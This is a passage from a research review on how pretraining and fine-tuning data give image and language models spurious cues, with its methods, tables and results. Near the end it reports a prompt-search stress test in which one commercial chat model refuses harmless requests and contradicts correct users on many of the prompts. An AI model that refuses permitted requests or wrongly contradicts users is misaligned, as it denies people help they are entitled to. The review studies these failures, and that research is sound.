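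Familiarity with the species can't be the full explanation either, as Lim and colleagues' results on Waterbirds already suggested. The web images used to train CLIP almost certainly include these species, yet the CLIP networks scored lowest in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a drawing unfamiliar because the fine-tuning data contain only photographs, but pretraining collections of billions of web images also contain drawings. Some of what they call extrapolation may therefore be recall from pretraining. This makes little difference when choosing a model, since the help comes from what the pretraining data covered either way. But it makes it hard to predict how a model will do on something that neither dataset contains.

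### Image-text models and their own cues

CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning. Given a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a polar bear", it picks the one whose representation is closest to the image's. Used this way, it did far better than ordinary ImageNet classifiers on sketches and other altered versions of ImageNet. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible explanations, including the number of training images, the captions and the training objective. They concluded that the diversity of the training images accounted for nearly all of the gain.

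Those test sets target the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers, so they may miss weaknesses specific to CLIP. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and Chen, 2024) introduces a test for these called CounterAnimal. It contains photographs of 45 ImageNet animal classes from the nature-observation app iNaturalist, sorted into usual and unusual backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow and polar bears on grass. CLIP models were clearly less accurate on the unusual backgrounds, whether trained on OpenAI's data or LAION, and some ordinary ImageNet classifiers had a smaller drop in accuracy. Larger models and better pretraining data reduced the drop.

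*SwordBench* (2026), for example, still uses CounterAnimal, training on its common backgrounds and testing on the uncommon ones. But two later analyses dispute how much of the drop is due to backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolates the animal from its surroundings before classifying it. For two of the strongest CLIP models, the drop barely changed, staying at about 10 and 6 points, so something besides the background must be making the photographs with uncommon backgrounds harder.

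*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masks parts of each picture and suggests that many of the errors come from unusual viewpoints, animals that appear larger or smaller than normal, and confusion between similar species. Animals in unusual places may often be further from the camera too. The drop on CounterAnimal is therefore better read as an upper limit on CLIP's reliance on backgrounds.

CLIP did better than linear classifiers on a different test. *From What to How* (2025) measures how well models separate true members of an ImageNet class from pictures that only contain something associated with it. Larger CLIP models did better at this than smaller ones. But CLIP was much worse than the linear classifiers at handling pictures with writing in them and ambiguous names, such as "crane" for the bird and the machine.

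Some of the distractors in that test are known artifacts of ImageNet, which CLIP was less likely to learn, while Wang and colleagues designed CounterAnimal to challenge CLIP. ImageNet models and CLIP therefore each look more robust on the test built around the other's cues. Pretraining on captioned web images seems to have replaced one set of spurious features with another, and it is unclear which set is larger.

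#### SpuriVerse

Newer models that take both images and text can answer open-ended questions about a picture, and nobody can list in advance the cues they might have learned. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from a model's mistakes. They collected 11,225 multiple-choice questions, out of about 56,000, that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o flagged 1,717 of these errors as possibly due to a spurious feature, and human reviewers agreed on 194 of them.

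For each of these questions, they generated ten new images with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. One question asks about the weather in a picture of someone holding an umbrella in sunshine, so half of its new images include an umbrella. They kept a question if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the feature. This left 124 spurious patterns. A few may have passed by luck, since 30 points is a difference of only three images out of ten.

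They tested 15 models. On the original 124 pictures, none matched the 40.7% that random guessing would score.

| Model | Original pictures | Generated, with the spurious feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
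| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |

The first column exaggerates the problem, especially for GPT-4o, because the questions are ones GPT-4o got wrong. The generated pictures are a fairer test, and the models scored 30 to 50 points lower on them than on ordinary questions from the same sources. But the models that did best on ordinary questions did not do best on the original pictures. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may have improved.

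Asking the models to reason step by step helped little. Warning them about spurious features and asking them to describe any they saw helped more. This raised GPT-4o's score on the original pictures from 16% to 42%, which is still about chance.

Fine-tuning on examples worked better. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was fine-tuned on the original pictures for some of the patterns, its accuracy on the unseen patterns rose from 35.2% to 45.6%. With the generated pictures, of which there are ten times as many, it reached 78.4%. The model had evidently learned something more general than a list of cues to ignore. However, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points, probably because cues such as an umbrella for rain are usually reliable.

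## When pretraining supplies the spurious cue

Pretraining makes a feature easier to use if it was useful in the pretraining data, even if it is not the intended feature of the new task. Pretraining can therefore replace one spurious feature with another, as CLIP's web images seem to have done with backgrounds. On Waterbirds, networks trained from random weights used yellow as a cue for landbirds, while networks pretrained on ImageNet relied on human faces instead.

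### Yellow patches and human faces

*MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) compared ResNet-50 networks trained on Waterbirds from scratch with networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The pretrained networks averaged 89.1% accuracy on the test images and 63.9% on the worst group, compared with 63.6% and 5.7% for the networks trained from scratch.

To find out which features each kind of network used, Shah and colleagues started from the idea that networks with different features also depend on different training images. A network that recognizes a canary by its color depends on other yellow images, while one that uses its shape depends on birds of a similar shape. They trained 50,000 networks of each kind on random halves of the training set. For every test image $x$, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output from the set $S'$ of training images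 it saw:

$$f(x, S') \approx \theta_x \cdot \mathbf{1}_{S'}$$

The vector $\mathbf{1}_{S'}$ has a 1 for each training image in $S'$ and a 0 for the rest, so each entry of $\theta_x$ estimates how much one training image affects the output on $x$. They took the $\theta_x$ vectors for one kind of network, subtracted whatever matched the vectors for the other kind, and looked for the largest patterns in the remainder.

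For networks trained from scratch, one such pattern picked out test images of yellow landbirds. For pretrained networks, another picked out landbirds with human faces in the background. These patterns only suggested which cues the networks used, so Shah and colleagues tested the cues by inserting patches into the test images. One patch was a yellow square 40 pixels wide, about 3% of the picture. The other was a face, placed in the background so that it didn't cover the bird. Since the bird stays the same, any change in the answer must come from the patch. The table gives the change in the networks' confidence that the bird is a landbird, averaged over all test images and 500 networks of each kind.

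| Inserted patch | Trained from scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | +12 points | −4 points |
| Human face | −1 point | +4 points |

Faces were already correlated with landbirds in Waterbirds, presumably because people appear in some of the photographs used for the land backgrounds. Training images with faces strongly influenced the pretrained networks' answers on test images with faces, but not the answers of networks trained from scratch, even though the correlation was the same for both. ImageNet photographs contain many people, so a network pretrained on them has probably already learned to detect faces, and fine-tuning only has to connect faces to a label.

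On Waterbirds this trade was beneficial, since the face cue is weaker than the yellow one and worst-group accuracy was 58 points higher with pretraining. But the networks trained from scratch had barely learned the task and used a different learning rate, so they are a poor guide to what a competent network without pretraining would rely on. The face patches came from ImageNet photographs, which may have made them easier for the pretrained networks to detect.

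The face cue fits the free-energy account, in which pretraining lowers the cost of whichever solutions it leaves the network near, intended or not.

### Planting a cue in the pretraining data

Shah and colleagues' pretrained networks learned the face cue from their fine-tuning data. A cue learned in pretraining can also survive fine-tuning on data that give no reason to use it, as Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) showed in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* They added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, which has 118 classes of dog, and left the labels unchanged. They pretrained ResNet-18 on these pictures and then trained it on other image collections that contained no squares. To test whether the cue had survived, they added the square to test images that the network had classified correctly and counted how often the answer became wrong.

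They had a mathematical reason to expect the cue to survive fine-tuning, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues later used the same reasoning to explain why pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs. If no fine-tuning image contains the cue, fine-tuning doesn't correct the weight that a linear classifier gave it in pretraining. The classifier will therefore keep a reaction to yellow squares for the same reason it keeps useful knowledge about night-time photographs.

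Salman and colleagues also used cues that occur naturally. From MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs, they made a pretraining set in which people appeared alongside dogs but never alongside cats. From CelebA they made one with 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 4,000 old men and 1,000 old women, and trained a network to tell old faces from young ones. They also took an ordinary ImageNet network, which associates round yellow shapes with tennis balls and mesh patterns with chain-link fences, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, which has neither class. The table shows whether each cue survived when they retrained only the last layer and when they fine-tuned all layers.

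| Cue in the pretraining data | Fine-tuning data | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on dogs | No squares | Survived | Survived, but weaker |
| Yellow square on dogs | Squares spread evenly over the classes | Partly survived | Removed |
| People next to dogs | Cats and dogs without people | Survived | Survived |
| Gender as a sign of age | Equal numbers of men and women at each age | Survived | Survived |
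| Tennis-ball and fence patterns | CIFAR-10 | Survived | Survived |

In the last row, drawing a fence pattern over the CIFAR-10 test images shifted the fine-tuned network's predictions towards one class. The same pattern had almost no effect on networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. Few real photographs contain such a pattern, so this sensitivity has little effect on accuracy on ordinary test images and would go unnoticed there.

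The network stayed sensitive to the yellow square after fine-tuning even when only a small share of the pretraining images had it, and making the square more common did not increase that sensitivity. Developers therefore can't assume that a rare correlation in the pretraining data is harmless. When all layers were fine-tuned, however, the other architectures that Salman and colleagues tried were less sensitive to the square than ResNet-18, so the evidence that this sensitivity survives is much stronger when most of the network stays frozen.

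Oddly, balanced data removed reliance on the square but not the link between gender and age. This may be because a square in the corner is easy to separate from a dog, while a network that learned age mostly from old men and young women may have features that mix age and gender. Le and colleagues found similarly mixed features in their skin-lesion network.

### How much fine-tuning data removes an inherited cue

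Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They pretrained a ResNet-50 to classify CelebA portraits as men or women, which makes gender about as easy to use as it can be. For comparison, they pretrained others on hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of these networks to recognize 11 other attributes from 1,024 images each. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in how often the network wrongly reported the attribute.

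The network pretrained on gender was more biased than all the comparison networks on only four attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Inherited bias was more likely when the attribute was more strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, and when it was harder to learn than gender. Networks without inherited bias also rely on spurious features under these conditions, so pretraining seems to have strengthened an existing tendency.

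More fine-tuning images removed the difference between the networks. They became equally biased at around 512 images for earrings, the least affected of the four, and at around 4,096 for bags under the eyes. With the whole training set of about 130,000 images, even a network trained from scratch matched the others in accuracy and bias.

Changing the mix of images took fewer resources than collecting thousands more. In one experiment, Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned MoCo, a public network pretrained without labels, to detect bags under the eyes. In the test set, 20% of the people with this attribute were women. They raised that share in the fine-tuning set by swapping in other images or giving some existing images more weight. In the table, AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it. A negative gap means the network falsely reports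 the attribute more often for men than for women.

| Share of women in fine-tuning | AUC, images swapped | Gap, images swapped | AUC, images reweighted | Gap, images reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.89 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Moving from 20% to 30% cut the gap by about 40% without lowering AUC. Reducing it further must lower AUC somewhat, because gender does help predict the attribute in this test set. But the fine-tuning data also tied bags under the eyes to men, so we can't tell from the table how much of the bias came from pretraining. With only 128 images, reducing the gap took larger changes to the mix.

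A small change in the fine-tuning data also made up for images missing from pretraining. Wang and Russakovsky tested networks on Dollar Street, a set of household objects photographed in many countries. After fine-tuning on 128 images, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a network pretrained on ImageNet had the right object among its top five guesses 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.1% for a network pretrained on a more geographically varied collection. Doubling the Dollar Street share, or about 13 more images, raised the ImageNet network's accuracy to 21.7%.

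Wang and Russakovsky think that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze most of the network. This explains the yellow square, but not the link between gender and age, which persisted after full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced faces. The pretraining task may also matter, since Salman and colleagues pretrained and fine-tuned on the same task, so the network had already learned to associate gender with the label it had to predict.

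### Memory and word frequency in language inference

Language models are pretrained on far more text than any labeled dataset contains, and some of what they memorize acts as a spurious feature. In language inference, whether the hypothesis is true should not affect the answer. But McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, found that LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were more likely to judge a hypothesis entailed when they seemed to have memorized it from their training text, a tendency the paper calls attestation bias. The researchers did not fine-tune the models, but gave them four worked examples in the prompt.

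They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, to gauge whether it had memorized the statement. Then they replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, so that the premise almost never implied the hypothesis and the right answer was almost always "no". For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "yes" when they had recognized the hypothesis as when they had not.

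Names seem to trigger these memories. GPT-3.5 found 92.3% of the true entailments in the original sentences. When McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with random ones of the same type, which leaves the right answers unchanged, it found 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. The more often a person or place appears in a model's training data, the worse the model seems to reason about new statements involving them.

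The models also used a cue based on word frequency, answering "yes" more readily when the premise's verb phrase was rarer than the hypothesis's. This cue often works because specific words are rarer than general ones and imply them, as "sprint" implies "run" but not the reverse. With random premises and the names hidden, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer "yes" wrongly when the premise's verb phrase was the rarer one.

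The next table shows each model's scores on ordinary test pairs, split by whether each cue gives the right or wrong answer. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

| Model | Memory cue right | Memory cue wrong | Frequency cue right | Frequency cue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |

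When McKenna and colleagues replaced names with labels such as "location X", the loss from the memory cue shrank for all three models, but the average loss from the frequency cue grew from 10 to 16 points. With one cue removed, the models apparently relied more on the other. Instructing them to ignore their prior knowledge changed little.

LLaMA and PaLM had no training after pretraining, so they can't have learned these cues from labeled inference data. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* and the later work on MNLI describe cues that come from the way crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) notes that cues from pretraining and cues from crowdworkers can produce much the same error, in which a model judges the hypothesis without using the premise. But McKenna and colleagues could not search the pretraining text, so they inferred what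 the models had memorized from the models' answers and estimated frequency from Google's counts of words in books.

#### Common sense after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can leave such a cue in place. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on PrOntoQA, a set of yes-or-no logic puzzles whose statements agree with common sense. For testing, they made two more versions with the same logic: one swaps the terms so that the statements contradict common sense, and the other replaces the terms with random strings such as "xvua".

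| Fine-tuning data | Common sense | Against common sense | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 original puzzles | 99.8% | 61.5% | 71.3% |
| 90% of the original puzzles | 100% | 58.0% | 77.3% |
| 90%, with letters in place of the terms | 99.3% | 91.5% | 95.5% |

The model did no better on the reversed puzzles when trained on 90% of the dataset than when trained on 100 examples, as one would expect if none of the extra puzzles were counterexamples. Accuracy fell by 23 points when common sense was no help and by another 19 when it was misleading.

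For the last row, GPT-4o-mini replaced the terms with random capital letters in both fine-tuning and testing. The improvement therefore comes from hiding the cue, and the model may still rely on common sense as much as before when it can see the words. Gui and Ji attribute the cue to pretraining but did not trace it to any data. Fine-tuning also contributed, because it rewarded a model for agreeing with common sense on every example. The same method made much less difference on CLadder, a set of cause-and-effect questions whose answers are harder to guess from common sense.

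### Which rule a model takes from a prompt

The few examples in a prompt can fit two rules equally well, just as a fine-tuning set can. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) uses such prompts to test which features GPT-3 prefers. The study does no fine-tuning, so any preference was there before the model saw the examples.

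Si and colleagues prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 labeled examples that fit two different rules. In one prompt, positive film reviews were labeled 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the model could be sorting by sentiment or by topic. Its label for a positive restaurant review shows which rule it used. They tested each pair of features on 1,200 items where the two rules disagreed. Both versions were strongly biased toward sentiment over topic, length, punctuation and the presence of particular words.

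On sentence pairs from MNLI, the original GPT-3's answers followed word overlap rather than entailment on 69.5% of test items, and topic (government or fiction) rather than entailment on 87.9%. The figures were 39.2% and 28.7% for a later version that had also been fine-tuned on examples of following instructions (instruction tuning). The later version also had different pretraining data, so the comparison can't establish that instruction tuning caused the drop.

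Counterexamples in the prompt were a weak remedy. Si and colleagues replaced half of the 16 examples with ones that fit only the intended rule. Averaged over inference, question answering and toxicity detection, the original GPT-3 then followed the intended rule 52.4% of the time, up from 39.5%, which amounts to no preference between the intended rule and the spurious cue. Half would be a very large share of counterexamples in fine-tuning data.

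Pretraining may favor sentiment over a final exclamation mark because sentiment helps predict many of the words in a review, while the exclamation mark predicts very little. Word overlap between two sentences also helps with prediction, because text often repeats itself, and a model can detect it without knowing any grammar. This explanation is a guess, and Si and colleagues leave open how the preferences arise from pretraining.

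### Following a preference back to the pretrained model

Two newer studies compare models that had the same fine-tuning data but different pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which developers fine-tune on human judgments to score another model's answers. The researchers had ten such models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores than models built on Meta's Llama to words about relationships, such as "love", and lower scores to words about individual achievement and freedom.

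The split also appeared in reward models that one developer had built from the two bases with the same preference data, and in ones that Christian and colleagues trained with identical data and settings. It was already present before any fine-tuning, in the probabilities that the pretrained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to the same words. Such a question has no correct answer, so this isn't a spurious heuristic in the strict sense. But the human judgments presumably included little about love and freedom, and the pretrained preference remains where fine-tuning data provide little evidence.

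In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied biases that are closer to errors, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question ("Do you intend to allocate more than 74%?") pulls the answer towards it. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds each, and scored every resulting model on 32 such biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The pattern held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets.

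Testing a pretrained model may not reveal which biases a fine-tuned version will inherit from it. Before fine-tuning, T5 scored close to zero on both measures of belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. After fine-tuning on its original instruction data, it scored 0.50 and 0.39, where the maximum is 1.

OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so their pretraining text may not explain why they behave differently. A cleaner test would pretrain copies of one model on different text, but Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive. Salman and colleagues could run the equivalent test on images because pretraining a ResNet-18 on ImageNet took them about an hour on a single graphics processor.

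## Whether larger models rely less on spurious heuristics

Larger pretrained models usually rely less on spurious heuristics after ordinary fine-tuning. On HANS, for example, BERT large relied on them less than BERT base did. Greater size alone doesn't reduce this reliance, and in some settings it increases it. Two papers that compared image classifiers of different sizes appear to contradict each other. One found that larger models did worse on rare groups, and the other found that they did better or about the same.

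### Memorizing the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained classifiers of increasing size on CelebA and Waterbirds. They upweighted rare groups, such as waterbirds on land, so that an error on one of these images added more to the loss than an error on a waterbird on water. As the models grew well past the size needed to fit every training image, average test error kept falling, but error on the rare groups rose.

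Upweighting works on small models because it makes the spurious feature useless. If every group has the same total weight, the background no longer predicts the bird, so a model that can't fit every image has to rely on the bird itself. A large model can instead rely on the background and memorize the images where the background is misleading.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues explain why it does so with a linear classifier. When such a classifier can fit all its training data, long training with gradient descent moves it towards the smallest weights that get every example right by a fixed margin:

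$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every example } i,$$

where each label $y_i$ is 1 or −1. Upweighting an example doesn't change this solution, because every example has to meet the same condition whatever its weight in the loss.

The input contains an intended feature, a spurious feature and many noise features. With enough noise features, each example's noise pattern is almost unrelated to the others', so the classifier can raise its score on one example with almost no effect on the others. If each noise pattern has squared length $r^2$, raising one example's score by $m$ this way adds $m^2/r^2$ to the squared norm of the classifier's weights.

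Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, 100 of them counterexamples, and $r^2 = 100$. The spurious feature is either 1 or −1. A weight of 1 on it gives 9,900 examples the required score of 1 and leaves the counterexamples at −1. Raising each counterexample's score by 2 adds 0.04, so the total is $1 + 100 \times 0.04 = 5$.

The intended feature is right on average but noisy, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 when multiplied by the label. Giving it a weight of 1 leaves half of the examples short of the required score, and the squared shortfall averages 0.5 over all examples. Memorizing enough to close those gaps adds $10{,}000 \times 0.5/100 = 50$, for a total of 51. The table varies the data.

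| Training data | Norm² of the spurious solution | Norm² of the intended solution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 counterexamples in 10,000 | 5 | 51 |
| 1,500 counterexamples in 10,000 | 61 | 51 |
| 100 in 10,000, intended feature with a fifth of the noise | 5 | 3 |
| 100 counterexamples and only 100 other examples | 5 | 2 |

The real minimum mixes both features, so these totals only show which one it relies on more. The second and third rows correspond to the two properties of the data that Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues identified as driving the effect: the balance between majority and minority groups, and how clean a signal the spurious feature gives. A new counterexample has its own noise pattern, so memorized noise doesn't help, and the classifier falls back on the spurious feature and gets the example wrong.

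The last row corresponds to their remedy of discarding majority examples until the groups are equally large. On Waterbirds this would leave 224 of the 4,795 training images. Discarding so much data can still help because, in the 10,000-example case, nearly all the memorization the intended solution requires comes from noisy majority examples. With those removed, the intended feature requires less memorization than the spurious one. In their experiments, this reduced worst-group error far more than upweighting did.

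### Larger models under ordinary training

Pham and colleagues left out the upweighting, which requires knowing the groups in advance. They trained ResNet, VGG, MobileNet and BERT models of varying depth and width with the ordinary average loss, starting ResNet and BERT from both pretrained and random weights. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA hair color, they used a CelebA task in which earrings are a spurious feature for lipstick, and MultiNLI (MNLI) with negation words in the hypothesis as the spurious feature. The table gives the group on which models did worst.

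| Task | Worst group | Training examples in it | Share | Larger pretrained models | Larger models from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | Better | No change |
| MultiNLI | Entailment with negation | 1,483 | 0.7% | Better | No change |
| CelebA hair color | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | No change | No change |
| CelebA lipstick | Earrings, no lipstick | 4,516 | 2.8% | No change | No change |

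On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18. Size never hurt in any of these settings.

What the models learned in pretraining is a more likely explanation than the number of counterexamples for why size helped on two tasks and not on the others. MultiNLI and the hair-color task have almost the same number of counterexamples and nearly the same share, yet size helped on only one of them. ImageNet contains many birds, and a bigger network can learn more about them. ImageNet's labels don't record a person's hair color or whether they are wearing lipstick. BERT learns the language that inference depends on from its pretraining text. The results from random weights also fit this explanation, because a larger network without pretraining has more capacity but no more knowledge.

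The comparison could have favored the larger models, because Pham and colleagues used the same learning rate and training length for every size within a series. The gains also started from a low baseline. Their ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds, while group DRO, which uses the group labels, had reached 84.6% in earlier work. They recommend larger pretrained models only when the groups are unknown.

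### Why the two results are compatible

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues also found that ordinary training did badly on the rare groups at every model size. Upweighting gives small models an advantage on these groups, but the advantage disappears as models grow and the weights stop mattering. Pham and colleagues used ordinary training, which doesn't provide this advantage at any size, so they were unlikely to see the same decline.

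The two studies also enlarged their models in different ways. The Waterbirds experiment in the 2020 paper used features from one fixed pretrained ResNet-18 and gave the classifier more and more random combinations of them. The bigger classifier could memorize more images but had no new information about birds. Pham and colleagues compared whole networks, each pretrained, and a pretrained ResNet-152 extracts better features than a ResNet-18. When they repeated the experiment with random combinations, but without upweighting, worst-group error fell at first and then stayed around 50% beyond 1,000 combinations.

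Extra capacity for memorization did not help the rare groups beyond a modest model size, and it cancelled the benefit of upweighting. Better pretrained features did help.

Mathematical work on the question has mostly studied ordinary training. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analyze random-feature models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer stays at its random starting values. They prove that making such a model larger always improves its predictions for the minority group, whereas a plain linear model can get worse on the minority as it grows. But in their setup the two groups have identical inputs and follow different rules, so nothing in the input marks an example as a counterexample. The setup is therefore a poor match for images of birds on the wrong background, where the mismatch is visible.

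Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, do include a spurious feature. They measure reliance on it by pairing the spurious part of one input with the intended part of an unrelated one, and calculating how far the model's output still varies with the first input's label. They prove that a random-feature model behaves like a linear regression with a penalty on squared weights, and that the strength of the penalty depends on how overparameterized the model is. A simplified case with one intended and one spurious feature, each 1 or −1 and with correlation $\alpha$ between them, shows why the penalty matters. Their formula then gives a reliance of

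$$C = \frac{\alpha^2 \tau}{(1+\tau)^2 - \alpha^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the effective penalty. Without a penalty, $C$ is zero. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.1$ it is 0.20, where a model that used only the spurious feature would score 0.9. The penalty has this effect because sharing the weight between two correlated features makes the sum of the squared weights smaller. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that the penalty with the lowest test error on ordinary data lies in a range where reliance is positive and rising. Tuning a model for ordinary accuracy therefore pushes it towards some reliance on the spurious feature.

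### Size and class balance

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) suggests that Pham and colleagues were, if anything, too pessimistic about size. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, an image network, and five sizes of BERT, from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. Models of the same type had the same pretraining data. The researchers tested the effect of training on equal numbers of each label, which doesn't require knowing the groups. In the original data, non-blond people outnumber blond people by 5.7 to 1 in CelebA, and non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones by 7.9 to 1 in CivilComments, a set of labeled online comments.

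With a suitable method of balancing the labels, larger models had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points among those that didn't. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, larger models did no better or did worse, most clearly on CivilComments.

The suitable method depends on whether the rare group belongs to the rarer or the more common label. On CelebA, repeating or upweighting examples of the rarer label makes the model see the same 1,387 blond men repeatedly, and worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which is consistent with the memorization account. Discarding examples of the more common label worked better on CelebA, but it hurt on Waterbirds because it cuts the 184 landbirds on water to about 56.

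LaBonte and colleagues also marked the size at which each series began to fit its training data perfectly. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept rising well past that size. On CivilComments it fell slightly, and BERT didn't fit MultiNLI perfectly at any size. So the ability to memorize every counterexample doesn't by itself make larger models worse. They say they don't know why the datasets differ. One possible reason, suggested by the linear model of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, is that the spurious feature gives a weaker signal relative to the intended one in Waterbirds and CelebA.

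Re-running the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with balanced labels made the benefit of size on Waterbirds much larger. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size, but the trend with size stayed flat.

### Language models with the same fine-tuning data

The models in these experiments had at most a few hundred million parameters. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared much larger ones from Tülu 3, a family of chat models that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1 and released with all the fine-tuning data. The models have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and all three were trained on the same examples in the first stage of fine-tuning.

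Developers combine fine-tuning data from many separate collections, which introduces accidental correlations. The phrase "I hope it is correct" ends 93% of the answers to one type of two-part math question, in more than 100,000 examples. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in a single set of coding problems, and the fine-tuned model tends to write code when a prompt uses formal vocabulary.

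To measure how strongly a model has learned such a correlation, Murray and colleagues insert the cue into ordinary prompts and record how much more often the behavior appears. For the comparison of sizes they chose three cues:

- a question in Malay or Indonesian, which goes with short answers
- the phrase "Write a Python function", which goes with code and no introduction
- a character's backstory in a math problem, which goes with one particular format for the solution

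Models of all three sizes had learned all three correlations. The 8-billion-parameter model followed them most consistently, but there was no other clear trend. Murray and colleagues conclude that scale does little to stop a model from learning them.

This is weaker evidence than it looks about spurious heuristics in the sense of HANS, because a short answer in Malay isn't wrong. The fine-tuning data do pair Malay with short answers, and a larger model's knowledge of the world gives it no reason to ignore that pattern. Such knowledge can help only where the cue leads to an answer that the model could recognize as mistaken.

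Tülu 3 also makes such mistakes. About 250 of its training examples ask when someone invented something they didn't invent, and the right answer corrects the question. After fine-tuning, the model also wrongly denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Because the examples included no true inventions, the model could fit them equally well by checking the facts or by denying the invention whenever a question has this form. Removing the false questions or adding true ones reduced the error, just as counterexamples did on HANS. Murray and colleagues did not report how this error changes with model size.

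Their tests of commercial models gave mixed results. They built a program to search for prompts that trigger a given behavior where it doesn't belong. It returned 75 prompts for each model and behavior, and they counted how many were real failures. The table compares two Anthropic models from 2025, and Opus is presumably the larger.

| Behavior out of place | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
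| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 1% |
| Contradicting the user | 52% | 9% |
| Analyzing a problem and ignoring the person's distress | 12% | 39% |
| Answering with unneeded code | 28% | 32% |

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Haiku said the sum was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes or training data of these models, so the differences may have nothing to do with scale.

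#### Surnames and invented people

The cleanest test of size in language models uses synthetic data. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with six facts each, such as birth city, university and employer. Each fact was the typical one for the person's surname with an adjustable probability $\rho$, and otherwise random. They pretrained models similar to GPT-2, with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 written versions of each of the first 10,000 profiles. Then they fine-tuned the models on questions about 5,000 of those people, plus questions about unknown people with the answer "I don't know".

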